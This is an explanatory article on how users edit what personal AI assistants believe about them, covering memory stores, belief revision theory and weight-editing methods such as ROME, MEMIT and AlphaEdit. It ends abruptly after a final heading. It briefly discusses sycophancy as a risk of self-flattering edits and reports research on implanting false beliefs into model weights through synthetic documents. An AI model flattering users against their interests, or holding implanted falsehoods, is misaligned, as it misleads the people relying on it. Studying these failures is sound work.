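# Side effects of user edits to what a personal AI model believes and values

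## What a personal model is and how a user can edit it

A personal model is an AI model together with the information it holds about one user, such as where she lives, what she does for work, which opinions she has voiced and how she likes to hear criticism. The big chat assistants (OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini) gather such information from conversations and let users change it. To edit a personal model is to deliberately add, replace or delete one piece of this information. An edit often affects more than the piece changed. A user who corrects her home city will want different restaurant tips, but would be surprised if the model's record of her taste in films changed too. How much else an edit changes depends partly on where the information is stored.

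### Where the information sits

All these assistants run on large language models. Such a model processes text as a series of words or word fragments and computes how probable each possible next one is. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The model computes these probabilities using numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and in ordinary use they stay the same across users and conversations. Information about one person can therefore influence an answer either through the text the model receives or through changes to its weights.

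Mara, an invented user, has told her assistant that she lives in Seattle. The simplest place to store that fact is a profile, a short text about the user that the software sends to the model with each request. "Mara lives in Seattle" then precedes every question she asks, whether or not it is relevant. *Customizing Emotional Support* (Zheng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes ChatLab, a prototype of this kind used by 22 people with moderate to high social loneliness. Participants filled in text boxes about themselves and about the chatbot they wanted. The website combined their entries into a bulleted prompt for the model, and participants could also edit that prompt directly.

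A profile has to stay short, because the model must process it with every request. A memory store can be much larger, because the software retrieves only a few of its saved records for each request, usually those that seem closest to the question. Mara's home city might be one record among several hundred and go months without affecting an answer. Changing a profile or a record is in-context editing, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and supplies the new fact as text.

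An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained for one user and attached to the model. In a common design called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), training leaves an original weight matrix W frozen and adjusts two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 adapter for it contains 65,536. Training would spread Mara's city, her hobbies and her dislike of small talk across those 65,536 numbers, without reserving a number for any single fact.

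Weight editing changes a small part of a model's existing weights so that the model gives a new answer on one matter. *Towards Effective Model Editing for LLM Personalization* (Huang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) proposes weight editing as a way to make preferences last. In the paper's example, a user mentions a shellfish allergy, and many turns later a model that has this information only in its context suggests crawfish étouffée and oysters.

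| Place | What the user can see | How she changes one item | How she deletes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | The whole text, if the product displays it | Rewrites the line | Erases the line |
| Memory store | The records, if the product lists them | Rewrites the record | Deletes the record and any other copy or source of it |
| Adapter | No readable content | Has the adapter trained again | Discards the adapter, and everything else in it |
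| Directly edited weights | No readable content | Has the weights edited again | Has the earlier numbers restored from a copy |

An ordinary user can inspect an adapter or edited weights only by asking the model questions. She will tend to ask about what she changed, which is a poor way to find out what else changed.

### What the main assistants allowed in late 2026

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use profiles and memory stores. The user controls that the three companies document act on text, and none of the companies offers an adapter or a weight edit for a single person. Huang and colleagues ran their experiments on openly downloadable models and a benchmark of invented user traits. On this evidence, weight editing for individual users is so far mainly a research method. Ordinary training on users' chats does change weights, but everyone shares those weights, and the training doesn't let a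 user edit a particular fact about herself.

Claude has the simplest memory store of the three. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, the system saves information as separate topics during a conversation and lists them all in the settings menu. The user can read, rewrite or delete each topic, or state a correction in a chat, and the change applies from the next conversation. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a company's old name, which the user corrects once, in one short file. Projects, however, have their own memory spaces. Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory* advises users to put anything that should apply in every tool, including projects, in the Profile section of the menu. Claude does not store religious beliefs, politics or health information unless the user opts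 in, so by default it keeps few of the opinions that a user might later want to revise.

Deleting a chat in Claude does not delete the memories that came from it. In the older version of the memory feature, which Anthropic still runs for a small number of organisations, the system instead writes one summary of all conversations and removes a deleted chat from it within 24 hours. A user could hardly guess which version applies to her.

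ChatGPT's saved memories, introduced in 2024, were separate notes that the model wrote during a chat, typically because the user had asked it to remember something. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the system that began to replace them in June 2026, in which a background process works through many past conversations and keeps revising an account of the user. She can read a memory summary and correct it, either by typing a correction or by highlighting a passage and correcting that. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that the summary may omit details ChatGPT can still use, and that the Sources list beneath an answer may not show every factor that shaped it. After making a change, a ChatGPT user can therefore check only the summary, whereas a ChatLab participant could check the full prompt.

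To remove a fact from ChatGPT completely, a user has to delete the saved memory and the chat where she first mentioned it. She also has to remove the fact from the summary, other chats (including archived ones), uploaded files and connected apps. Switching memory off doesn't delete old chats, and ChatGPT may derive new memories from them if she switches it on again.

Gemini combines a profile with a search through the user's own material. Users can add, edit and delete single lines in the profile, such as "Remember that I don't own a car", according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. Gemini also draws on past chats, which is on by default according to Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*, and on Gmail, Photos and other Google services if the user connects them. The search is harder to correct than the profile. Android Authority's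 *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time* (2026) reported in August that an activity log had largely replaced Gemini's readable list of memories, so users often have to delete whole chats that they only suspect of causing trouble. 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Past Chats’ personalization to free users* (2026) notes that users can still ask Gemini whether it used past chats for an answer.

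To remove information that came from a connected app, Google tells users to delete every chat that contains it and also disconnect the app, since either source alone could supply it again. Gemini also uses inferences that nobody wrote down. Android Authority relays the example of a parent who goes to golf courses for their child's sake, which leads Gemini to infer that the parent loves golf. The parent can't delete a "loves golf" entry because none exists, but can tell Gemini that it is wrong.

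OpenAI's "Don't mention this again" control reduces later references to a detail without deleting the original source. *Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, 2026), an interview study of 14 users of virtual characters and AI companions, distinguishes permission to keep a piece of information, permission to use it in a given situation, and permission to mention it openly. A user who hides an embarrassing fact has clearly withdrawn permission to mention it, but she may believe she has withdrawn all three.

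The interviews also show why a system cannot treat every contrary remark as an edit. When one participant asked for something iced to cool down, the companion reminded her not to have anything cold, because of a stored preference. She wanted an exception for one day. The opposite failure occurs when a user does mean a lasting change and the system keeps the old statement alongside the new one. The writer at Android Authority describes giving an assistant a new editing rule, after which it may alternate between the new rule and the old. This is one person's experience, not a measurement, but any store that adds records more readily than it removes them can easily produce this fault.

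### Facts, preferences and traits of the model

An edit can concern a fact about the user, a preference of the user, or a value or trait of the model. Much of the literature does not distinguish between them. Huang and colleagues represent every edit as a subject, a relation and an object, where a new object replaces the old one. They count "I have a dog" and "I work as a teacher" as preferences, along with "I enjoy hiking". OpenAI's *Dreaming* lists "I live near San Francisco" as a preference because it determines which local tips are relevant.

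Facts about the user, her preferences and the model's traits differ in whether she can be wrong about them and in how much of the model's behavior they affect. Mara can be wrong about a fact, and her landlord's ledger may show it. She can hardly be wrong about whether she prefers gentle criticism, although she may change her mind. A trait of the model, such as its readiness to contradict people, affects more than its remarks about Mara. Suppose she asks for gentle feedback and then submits a builder's quote for review. If the edit has changed only her recorded preference, the assistant will soften its comments on her own writing but still point out that the builder is overcharging. If the edit has made the model itself less critical, it may accept the quote without objection. The two are easy to confuse because a preference about feedback can take effect only through the model's behavior.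 ChatLab's prompt contained both the user's description of herself and the character she wanted the chatbot to have.

### Mara's three edits

Mara makes three edits, which will serve as test cases throughout.

- **Edit 1** changes her home from Seattle to Portland, Oregon. It replaces a fact that used to be true with one that is true now.
- **Edit 2** changes "wants blunt feedback" to "wants gentle feedback". It replaces a preference.
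- **Edit 3** replaces "missed three rent payments this year" with "good with money". The missed payments did happen. Mara removes a specific, unwelcome fact and puts a favourable opinion of herself in its place.

A ripple effect is any change that an edit causes elsewhere in the model's answers. Some ripple effects are required changes, which ought to happen because the edited fact implies them. Washington State charges sales tax and Oregon does not, so after Edit 1 the assistant should give Mara a different total for a bicycle bought near home. Spillover is a ripple effect that ought not to happen, such as the assistant placing Seattle's Space Needle in Portland after Edit 1, or no longer telling Mara about errors in her spreadsheets after Edit 2. The danger with Edit 3 is that the assistant encourages her to take on a car loan it would earlier have questioned. That would be sycophancy,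 which is agreement or praise when the user needs correction or doubt, and Mara's own edit would have given the assistant grounds for it.

A required change can also fail to happen. If Mara's memory store contains the record "takes the light rail to work from Capitol Hill", a Seattle district, Edit 1 makes that record false without changing it. The record becomes a stale memory, which is a memory that a later change has made false but nobody has marked as outdated. In OpenAI's example, a traveller who is back in California asks for take-out that is still open. The assistant, relying on a record of the trip, replies that it is about 5:19 on Sunday morning in Singapore and suggests McDonald's. OpenAI's newer system is meant to rewrite such a record once the trip is over.

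Locality is the degree to which an edit avoids spillover. Huang and colleagues state it as a strict condition. Let f(x) be the model's answer to a question x before the edit, g(x) its answer afterwards, and E the set of questions the edit concerns. The edit should bring g(x) as close as possible to the desired answer for every x in E, while keeping g(x) exactly equal to f(x) for every x outside E.

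Drift is a broad shift in the model's tone, values or accuracy after one or many edits. Mara's assistant would have drifted if, after dozens of edits, it praised everything she showed it or had become worse at arithmetic. Questions about Portland would not reveal this drift.

The locality formula does not specify which questions belong in E, and choosing them is the hardest decision. If E contains only questions about where Mara lives, a change to the price the assistant gives for the bicycle counts as damage, even though that change is required. A wider E allows the new price, but it may also allow the assistant to guess that Mara has taken up cycling because she now lives in Portland.

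## Deciding what an edit should change and what it should leave alone

Researchers usually choose E, the set of questions an edit concerns, by starting from the edited fact. Huang and colleagues apply a function that turns the fact's subject and relation, here Mara and her home city, into a set of "relevant" questions. They do not define "relevant" further, so nobody could yet follow the instruction "change only this".

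On a narrow reading, E for Edit 1 contains only "Where does Mara live?" and rewordings of it. "Which hardware shop near me is open?" and "When should I leave for work?" fall outside E, so the assistant would have to keep recommending a shop in Seattle and timing her trip from Capitol Hill. Her time zone also falls outside E. The old answer is still correct because Portland shares Seattle's time zone, but if she had moved to Denver, her 9 a.m. reminder would reach her at 10.

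Huang and colleagues go beyond the narrow reading in their own tests. After an edit that adds hiking as a user's hobby, they ask what the user should do this weekend and expect the hobby to affect the answer. Benchmarks such as RippleEdits test further consequences of an edit, but someone still has to decide which ones to test. A rule that included only what the new fact implies would cover too little, because "Mara lives in Portland" implies very little by itself. The assistant can draw a conclusion about her commute only by combining that fact with what it believes about her job.

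### Minimal change

Philosophers and computer scientists study this problem under the name of belief revision. Their standard theory is called AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains it in detail. AGM represents what someone believes as a set of sentences, K, which includes everything that follows logically from the sentences in it. Expansion (K + p) adds a sentence p and its consequences. Contraction (K ÷ p) removes p, along with enough other sentences that the rest no longer imply it. Revision (K \* p) adds p and removes whatever contradicts it, which amounts to giving up the belief that p is false and then adding p:

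K \* p = (K ÷ not-p) + p

A revision has to satisfy six basic postulates:

- Closure: the new set contains everything that follows from it.
- Success: the new set contains the new belief.
- Inclusion: the new set contains nothing beyond the old beliefs, the new belief and what follows from them together.
- Vacuity: if the new belief contradicts none of the old ones, all the old ones stay.
- Consistency: the new set contains no contradiction, unless the new belief contradicts itself.
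- Extensionality: two logically equivalent ways of wording the new belief lead to the same result.

The guiding idea is minimal change, which means giving up a belief only when forced to and then giving up as few as possible. This sounds like the principle that E needs, but it often fails to pick out a single answer. Suppose Mara's memory store contains three records:

1. Mara's office is in Seattle.
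2. Mara goes to her office every weekday.
3. Mara lives in the same city as any place she goes to every weekday.

Together, the three records imply that she lives in Seattle, so the assistant cannot keep them all once it accepts that she lives in Portland. It can keep any two. Dropping record 1 would mean she has a new office, dropping record 2 would mean she now works from home, and dropping record 3 would mean she has a very long commute. Each option drops one record, so the assistant cannot choose between them by counting how many it loses.

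AGM deals with such ties by adding a ranking. A selection function picks the best of the largest sets of beliefs that could survive, and the contraction keeps only the beliefs that all the chosen sets share. If the assistant ranks all three pairs equally, it loses everything it knew about Mara's work, because no record appears in all three. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by their usefulness in inquiry and deliberation, so that a law of nature outranks a single observation. That is little help with the records about Mara's office, so the assistant would do better to ask her whether she has changed jobs.

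AGM also doesn't guarantee that a revision will leave unrelated beliefs alone. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the postulates allow a revision that discards every old belief whenever the new one contradicts any of them. The assistant could learn that Mara lives in Portland, forget her taste in films and still satisfy all six postulates. Rohit Parikh and others have since added conditions that divide the beliefs into parts that share no basic vocabulary and limit the change to the parts the new belief concerns. These conditions could work for a store of separate sentences, but they are harder to apply to a language model, whose weights do not contain a list of sentences to divide.

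### A test against an ideal reasoner

Peter Hase and colleagues applied these difficulties to language models in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024), which lists twelve open problems. One is that several revisions can fit a new fact equally well. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, it could conclude that both are American, both are Canadian, or both are from somewhere else. Another is that edits lack context. A typical test edit pairs the words "The Space Needle is in" with the new ending "London" and gives no source or evidence, whereas a person who heard this would want to know who said it. The right response also depends on what the model already believes, which researchers had not considered when they evaluated edited models.

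Many consequences of an edit are only probable, which makes them hard to label. Suppose biologists discover a new species and the model learns that it is a vertebrate. Experts may disagree about what probability the model should then give to the animal being venomous. If half of them say 10% and half say 60%, the average of 35% matches none of their estimates.

Hase and colleagues therefore built an artificial world in which they could calculate the right answers. They took 100,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and made some properties depend on others, so that a person's occupation depended partly on where they had studied. From these they generated a body of text and trained a small language model on it from scratch. They also fitted a Bayesian model, which calculates how confident an ideal reasoner would be after reading the same text and accepting the edit. For occupations it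 uses the rule

P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | university) × P(university),

where the sum runs over all the universities the person might have attended. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of one university's graduates are politicians, against 10% of another's. If an edit makes the ideal reasoner 95% sure that someone attended the first and 5% sure of the second, the probability that this person is a politician becomes 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 57.5%.

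The most informative edits were those that changed the ideal reasoner's answer to a dependent question. After these edits, the language model's accuracy on the edited fact rose from 90% to 100%, but its accuracy on the dependent fact about the same person fell from 97% to 1%. Its accuracy on the same kinds of facts about other people hardly changed. One edit changed a woman's university, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model did not make that inference.

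These edits met the narrow objective nearly perfectly, since they changed the edited answer and almost nothing else. The researchers could see the failure only because they had worked out what else should change. The failure may be larger or smaller in current assistants, because the experiment used one editing method on a model with just 83 million weights. Even before the edits, the model assigned inconsistent probabilities to a statement and to the claim that the statement is true, and the edits made this somewhat worse.

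### Whether a language model has beliefs to edit

All of this assumes that a language model has beliefs, which Hase and colleagues give several reasons to doubt. A model trained on the writing of many people may imitate whichever kind of author fits the text so far, in which case an edit might change what one imagined author believes but not what the others believe. Or the model may be more like a database, which stores what people put into it whether or not it is consistent. Training also teaches a model to predict the next word in a fixed collection of text, which gives it little practice in revising beliefs. Training it for a few more steps on one sentence about Mara may therefore not resemble changing one's mind.

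*Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) adds evidence that models give up even basic claims under pressure. Some models accepted that Barcelona is the capital of Spain after the researchers argued that friends should trust each other. Newer models often resisted for longer, but the researchers still found ways to make them abandon or suspend the claims tested. This is evidence against models having deeply anchored beliefs, but weaker evidence against their having beliefs at all, since people can be talked out of things too.

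The best reply comes from Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They reason that if a model has a degree of belief, a single number should predict its answers to many different questions about the same matter. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas, such as deciding whether a patient needs a test for kidney disease, and used 16 prompts per case to ask for probabilities, decisions or bets. They inferred the number from some answers and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. Imran and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, likewise found that larger and more capable models adjust their confidence more coherently when they read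 new evidence.

Neither study edited a model's weights. Slocum, Minder and colleagues did in *Believe It or Not* (2025), and their results depended on the method. They tried to convince a model of falsehoods, such as that cakes bake at 450°F. After training on tens of thousands of invented documents, the model often treated a falsehood like a real belief, relying on it in related tasks and defending it when challenged. At least some beliefs are therefore editable in this practical sense. A false statement in the prompt also influenced related tasks, but the model tended to abandon it when challenged. Small targeted changes to the weights did poorly on both tests.

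These were false claims about the world, and the model had learned otherwise in training. It has learned nothing about where Mara lives, so it probably resists a line in her profile less. A belief can also belong to a model together with the text in front of it. Smolin and Wilder found that about half the variation in a model's stated probabilities for a given case depended on which reasoning it had already written down. In an assistant that uses profiles, the belief Mara edits is held by the model and her profile together.

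### What a user may mean by an edit

Even an ideal reasoner would need to know why Mara changed her city. If she moved last week, the assistant's answers about last year are still right, but if it had recorded the wrong city from the start, those answers are wrong too. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon drew this distinction in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992), using "revision" for new information about an unchanged world and "update" for a change in the world. They showed that the AGM postulates must be drastically modified to cover updates.

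An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why it matters whether new information describes how things already were or reports a change. You know that a table has either a book or a magazine on it, but not both. If someone tells you that there is a book on it, you conclude that there is no magazine. If they tell you that they have just put a book there, you can't conclude this, because the magazine may already have been there. Attaching a time to each belief distinguishes the two cases. *Reglos* (2026) describes a memory system that records both when a fact holds and when the system learned it. When a user changes her mind, the system marks the old fact as ended and keeps it as history.

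A user may also be stating an aspiration or hiding something. She might enter "lives in Portland" because she hopes to move there, or because she doesn't want Seattle to appear on a screen she shares with a colleague. Each case would require different changes, even though the new line would look the same.

| What Mara means | Edit 1: Seattle to Portland | Edit 2: blunt to gentle feedback | Edit 3: missed payments to "good with money" |
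|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting an error | Answers about past years change too. | The assistant drops guesses based on the old record, such as "thick-skinned". | Does not apply, because she did miss the payments. |
| Reporting a change in her life | Shops, taxes and commute change from the date of the move. Seattle remains her former home. | Future feedback is gentler. The old preference remains true of the past. | The missed payments stay, with their dates. Advice can take account of any better months since. |
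| Stating an aspiration | The assistant helps her look for flats in Portland. Today's weather is still Seattle's. | The assistant tries a gentler tone and asks whether it suits her. | The assistant helps her budget. Advice on loans still takes the missed payments into account. |
| Hiding something | The assistant stops mentioning Seattle and asks whether it may still use it. | The assistant stops mentioning that she ever asked for bluntness. | The assistant stops mentioning the payments, but does not treat their absence as evidence that she paid on time. |

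In Edit 1, Mara reports a change. Edit 2 could be a correction or a change, and the difference matters mainly for what the assistant inferred from the old preference. One participant interviewed by Guo and colleagues complained that an AI companion still considered them guarded even when they spoke openly. The description may always have been wrong, or the participant may have opened up since it was made.

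Edit 3 combines two requests. "Good with money" does not logically contradict "missed three rent payments this year", since a careful person can have a bad year. Under the vacuity postulate, an assistant that accepted the favourable opinion would keep the missed payments. It deletes them only because Mara asks it to. The assistant could delete them and still hesitate to accept the opinion. Some successors to AGM drop the success postulate, so a reasoner may reject a new belief or accept only part of it. *Reglos* offers a practical middle course by labelling each fact as the user's own belief, an objective fact or something the assistant said. If "good with money" were labelled as Mara's own belief, the assistant would know how she sees herself, but whether a bank should lend to her would remain open.

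### Conclusions drawn from a deleted record

When Mara deletes a record without replacing it, the assistant may still hold conclusions it drew from that record. For example, it may have concluded from the missed payments that she should avoid new debt, and saved that separately. Such derived records are common. In a test reported in *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a model wrote 967 memories of its own from 2,795 turns of conversation. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a claim in a profile can stay active after the conversation it came from is gone.

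One answer is that an edit should remove a conclusion that has lost all its support. Belief revision theorists model this with a belief base, which lists only the beliefs that someone holds independently and derives the rest from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will back a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently, while Bob expects Smith to vote with her party. When both learn that the party opposes the subsidy, Abe still expects her to vote for it and Bob now expects her to vote against it, a difference that a list of their original conclusions would not have revealed.

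An assistant therefore has to store its reasons. If Mara has also said that she is saving for a deposit on a house, the assistant still has a reason to advise her against new debt and can keep that advice. If the missed payments were the only reason, the assistant should drop the advice.

Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, proposes a stricter rule. Deleting a message should also delete every reply the model wrote with that message in its input, then every reply written with those replies in its input, and so on. In her example, a user deletes the statement that she lives in Paris, but a reader can still work out where she lives from later replies. The strict rule removes those replies even if nobody notices the clue. It also removes many harmless replies. The software sends Mara's profile with every request, so deleting one line would also delete everything the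 assistant had written since she added that line. To limit this, Ohrimenko's own system gives the model only the most relevant past messages each time.

*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) compares an assistant that learned a secret and then deleted it with an otherwise identical one that never learned it. After the original record was deleted, a single question still recovered the secret from the first assistant in about two thirds of cases, and never from the second. This result is unsurprising, because the system had copied the secret word for word into a summary. The comparison is more useful because it gives deletion a clear goal, which is that the assistant should behave as if the user had never told it the secret. When the researchers rebuilt each affected summary from the remaining records, they could no longer recover the secret. Rebuilding also keeps any conclusion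 that the remaining records support.

The right rule depends on why Mara deletes a record. If the record was false, the assistant should drop any conclusions based on it alone. If it is out of date, conclusions about the past can stay. If it is private, the assistant also has to remove conclusions that would reveal it, including true ones with other support. Applying any of these rules requires knowing which records led to which conclusions, and *Always-On Agents* (2026) notes that systems which condense many records into a loose summary have already lost that information. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) recommends that each memory show its source conversation and that the system keep the user's statements separate from its interpretations of them.

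If Mara deletes the assistant's knowledge of her missed rent payments, the assistant should be as if she had never mentioned them, whether or not she should be free to delete them. It would then not know whether she pays her rent on time. It would have one less reason to question the car loan, but no new reason to call her good with money.

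## Writing a user's facts and opinions into the model's weights

Mara can find a record in a memory store and rewrite it, but a model's weights contain no such record, so anyone editing them must first work out which numbers to change. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method for this called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). Two widely used successors, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, build on it.

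### How ROME changes one fact

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer represents every word as a list of numbers, called a vector, and updates it in two ways. Attention brings in information from earlier words, and a feed-forward network then processes each word's vector separately. The first of the network's two weight matrices helps turn the vector into a longer one, the key k. The second, W, multiplies the key to produce the network's output, the value v = Wk.

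ROME treats W as a lookup table. When the model reaches the end of "Space Needle", the key identifies the Space Needle and the value contains what the model has learned about it, such as that it is in Seattle. Unlike an ordinary table, W uses the same numbers for every key, so a change made for one key can affect others.

To find out which layers matter for recalling a fact, Meng and colleagues used a procedure called causal tracing. They ran the model on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saved all its internal vectors. They then ran it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", which made the right answer less probable. They repeated the noisy run, restoring one saved vector each time, and measured how much of the lost probability came back. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the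 right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one vector in layer 15, at the last word of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. The feed-forward networks accounted for most of this effect, so the researchers concluded that those in the middle layers supply facts about a subject. They conjectured that any one of these layers could store any fact, and ROME edits just one layer.

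The edit itself takes three steps:

1. **Find the key.** The software runs the subject through the model after 50 short random openings and averages the keys at the subject's last word.
2. **Compute the new value.** A search finds a value that makes the model likely to give the new answer when it replaces the network's normal output. The search also penalises changes to how the model completes "[subject] is a", which helps preserve other knowledge of the subject.
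3. **Change the matrix.** The software alters W so that the key now produces the new value, while disturbing other keys as little as possible.

The third step has an exact formula:

W′ = W + d (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k), where d = v − Wk.

Here v is the new value and d is the change the edit should make to the layer's output. C summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text, and its inverse steers the update away from directions that ordinary text uses heavily. The update multiplies one column of numbers by one row, which makes it a matrix of rank one and gives the method its name. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. For any other key n, the output shifts by

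d × (kᵀC⁻¹n) / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

The fraction measures how much the two keys overlap. At zero, the edit doesn't affect the other key, and at one, it applies to the other key in full.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of false statements that a model would not have learned in training. After ROME edited GPT-2 XL, the false answer was more probable than the true one in practically every case, and in 96.4% of rephrasings. For related subjects that should not have changed, the true answer remained more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the new statement, reduced that figure to 40.4%. When the researchers changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the edited model described him working with a physician and still placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy. Two competing methods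 also changed Millikan's field to medicine.

A ROME edit stores a fact in only one direction. An edit that stores "The Space Needle is in Seattle" does not also store "Seattle's landmark is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. After Edit 1, Mara's assistant might correctly say where she lives but fail to mention her when asked who lives in Portland.

### Spillover in two dimensions

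For example, suppose keys have only two numbers and C is the identity matrix, so it drops out of the formula. The edited key is (1, 0), and a neighbouring key, whose output should stay the same, is (0.8, 0.6). Their overlap is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8, so the neighbour's output changes by 0.8 times the change made to the edited key's output. A third key, (0, 1), has no overlap with the edited key, so its output does not change.

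In *Knowledge in Superposition*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) measured the same overlap, with the real C, between 128 subjects in eleven language models. Most overlaps were close to zero, and they tended to be smaller in larger models, but a few were very large. In the first layer of four of the models, the overlap between Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky exceeded 0.95. Editing that layer to make French the native language of one man would also make it the native language of the other.

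Overlap this high is rare, but it occurs between subjects that resemble each other, and a personal model holds many such subjects. If Mara has two friends called Anna, an edit about one is more likely to change the model's answers about the other than its answers about the capital of France.

### Many edits at once

ROME inserts one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands of facts with a method called MEMIT. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, the main difference lies in how strictly each method enforces an edit. ROME requires the edited key to produce exactly the new value. MEMIT looks for the matrix with the smallest total squared error over old and new facts together, and accepts that some edits may fall slightly short. Its update is

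Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹,

where the columns of K₁ are the keys of the new facts, the columns of R are the changes they require, and C₀ represents the old keys. A larger C₀ gives old facts more weight.

With the single edit from the two-dimensional example and C₀ equal to the identity matrix, MEMIT would write half of the edit at (1, 0) and move the neighbour by 0.4. The neighbour still moves by 0.8 of the change at the edited key, so the compromise makes the edit smaller but no more local. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (six in the 6-billion-weight model GPT-J). After 10,000 MEMIT edits, GPT-J gave the new answer to 96.7% of the edited questions, compared with 21.0% after 10,000 ROME edits applied one after another.

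Those 10,000 facts concerned many different subjects, whereas the facts in a personal model mostly concern one person. Dong, Shen and Xia (2025), in *MEMIT-Merge*, showed that MEMIT works poorly when many facts share a subject. MEMIT computes a key from the subject and the words before it, so "Mara lives in Portland" and "Mara prefers gentle feedback" have the same key. The two facts require different values, but W can return only one value for a given key. When the researchers edited batches of facts about a single "John Smith", success dropped sharply with just two facts in a batch and fell below 50% with ten. Success barely dropped for batches of the same size about different people.

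Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, learned 38% of 100 facts about John Smith. Dong and colleagues raised the figure to 71% by computing one shared value for all the facts about a subject. At that rate, a user with a hundred recorded facts would still lose more than a quarter of them. The failed edits also made locality, the share of unrelated facts left unchanged, look misleadingly good. Ordinary MEMIT scored 98% in the John Smith test, against 82% when the facts were about different subjects, because most of the John Smith edits had not taken effect.

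### Protecting chosen keys

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, added a way to shield existing knowledge. They collect the keys that should not change in a matrix K₀ and compute a projection matrix P, which removes from any vector the part that lies along those keys. Replacing the update Δ with ΔP gives

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀,

so the protected keys produce the same values as before, however large the update is.

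In the two-dimensional example, let the neighbour n = (0.8, 0.6) be the protected key. The projection is P = I − nnᵀ, which turns the edited key (1, 0) into (0.36, −0.48). Suppose that, as in ROME, the edited key must still receive the whole edit. The update then has to be divided by 0.36, which gives the edit d multiplied by the row (1, −1.33). The outputs shift as follows:

| Key | Shift without protection | Shift with the neighbour protected |
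|---|---|---|
| Edited key (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Neighbour (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.8 × 1 − 0.6 × 1.33 = 0 |
| Unprotected key (0, 1) | 0 | −1.33 |

Protecting the neighbour reduces its shift to zero, but the key (0, 1), which the ordinary edit did not move, now moves by 1.33 times the edit in the opposite direction. In two dimensions, only one direction is at right angles to the neighbour, so the whole update has to lie along it. The edited key lies only partly along that direction, so the update has to be larger, and it moves (0, 1) so far because that key lies mostly along the same direction.

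Real models have far more dimensions than this example. A key in Llama 3 8B contains 14,336 numbers, so the update will usually be almost at right angles to an arbitrary unprotected key and barely change the output for it. However many dimensions there are, the update still has to be longer when the edited key overlaps with a protected one. With a single protected key, it becomes 1.67 times as long at an overlap of 0.8, as in this example, and 3.2 times as long at 0.95. If the two keys are identical, no edit is possible.

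AlphaEdit itself may write only part of an edit, because its formula also penalises large updates. With the published penalty weight, it would write only about 26% of the edit in the two-dimensional example and move (0, 1) by −0.35. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes the same effect in real models, where an edit can lose strength if its key overlaps heavily with the protected keys.

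The protection is also only approximate. Fang and colleagues take their protected keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, and these keys occupy nearly every direction to some degree. To leave room for edits, AlphaEdit treats directions that the keys hardly use as if they were empty. *BetaEdit* (2026) found that the outputs for protected keys in Llama 3 8B changed more as edits accumulated, and often changed more than under MEMIT, which has no projection.

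Answers about related subjects nevertheless held up better under AlphaEdit. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, Fang and colleagues found that the true answer was still more probable than the new one for 67.9% of related subjects, against 51.6% with MEMIT and 89.5% before editing. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) obtained 69.0% on the same test. It also found that in Phi-3 and Gemma 2, which have somewhat different internal designs, the new answer became more probable than the old one in fewer than half the cases. It is also unclear how much of the protection comes from the projection. *FisherEdit* (2026) examines two alternative explanations, the penalty on large updates and the cut-off for "empty" directions.

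Wikipedia has nothing about Mara's sister or her rent, so AlphaEdit doesn't deliberately protect the keys for those facts. It does use another penalty to discourage changes to earlier edits, but if her earlier edits share a key with the new one, that penalty directly opposes the new edit.

### Storing preferences as edits

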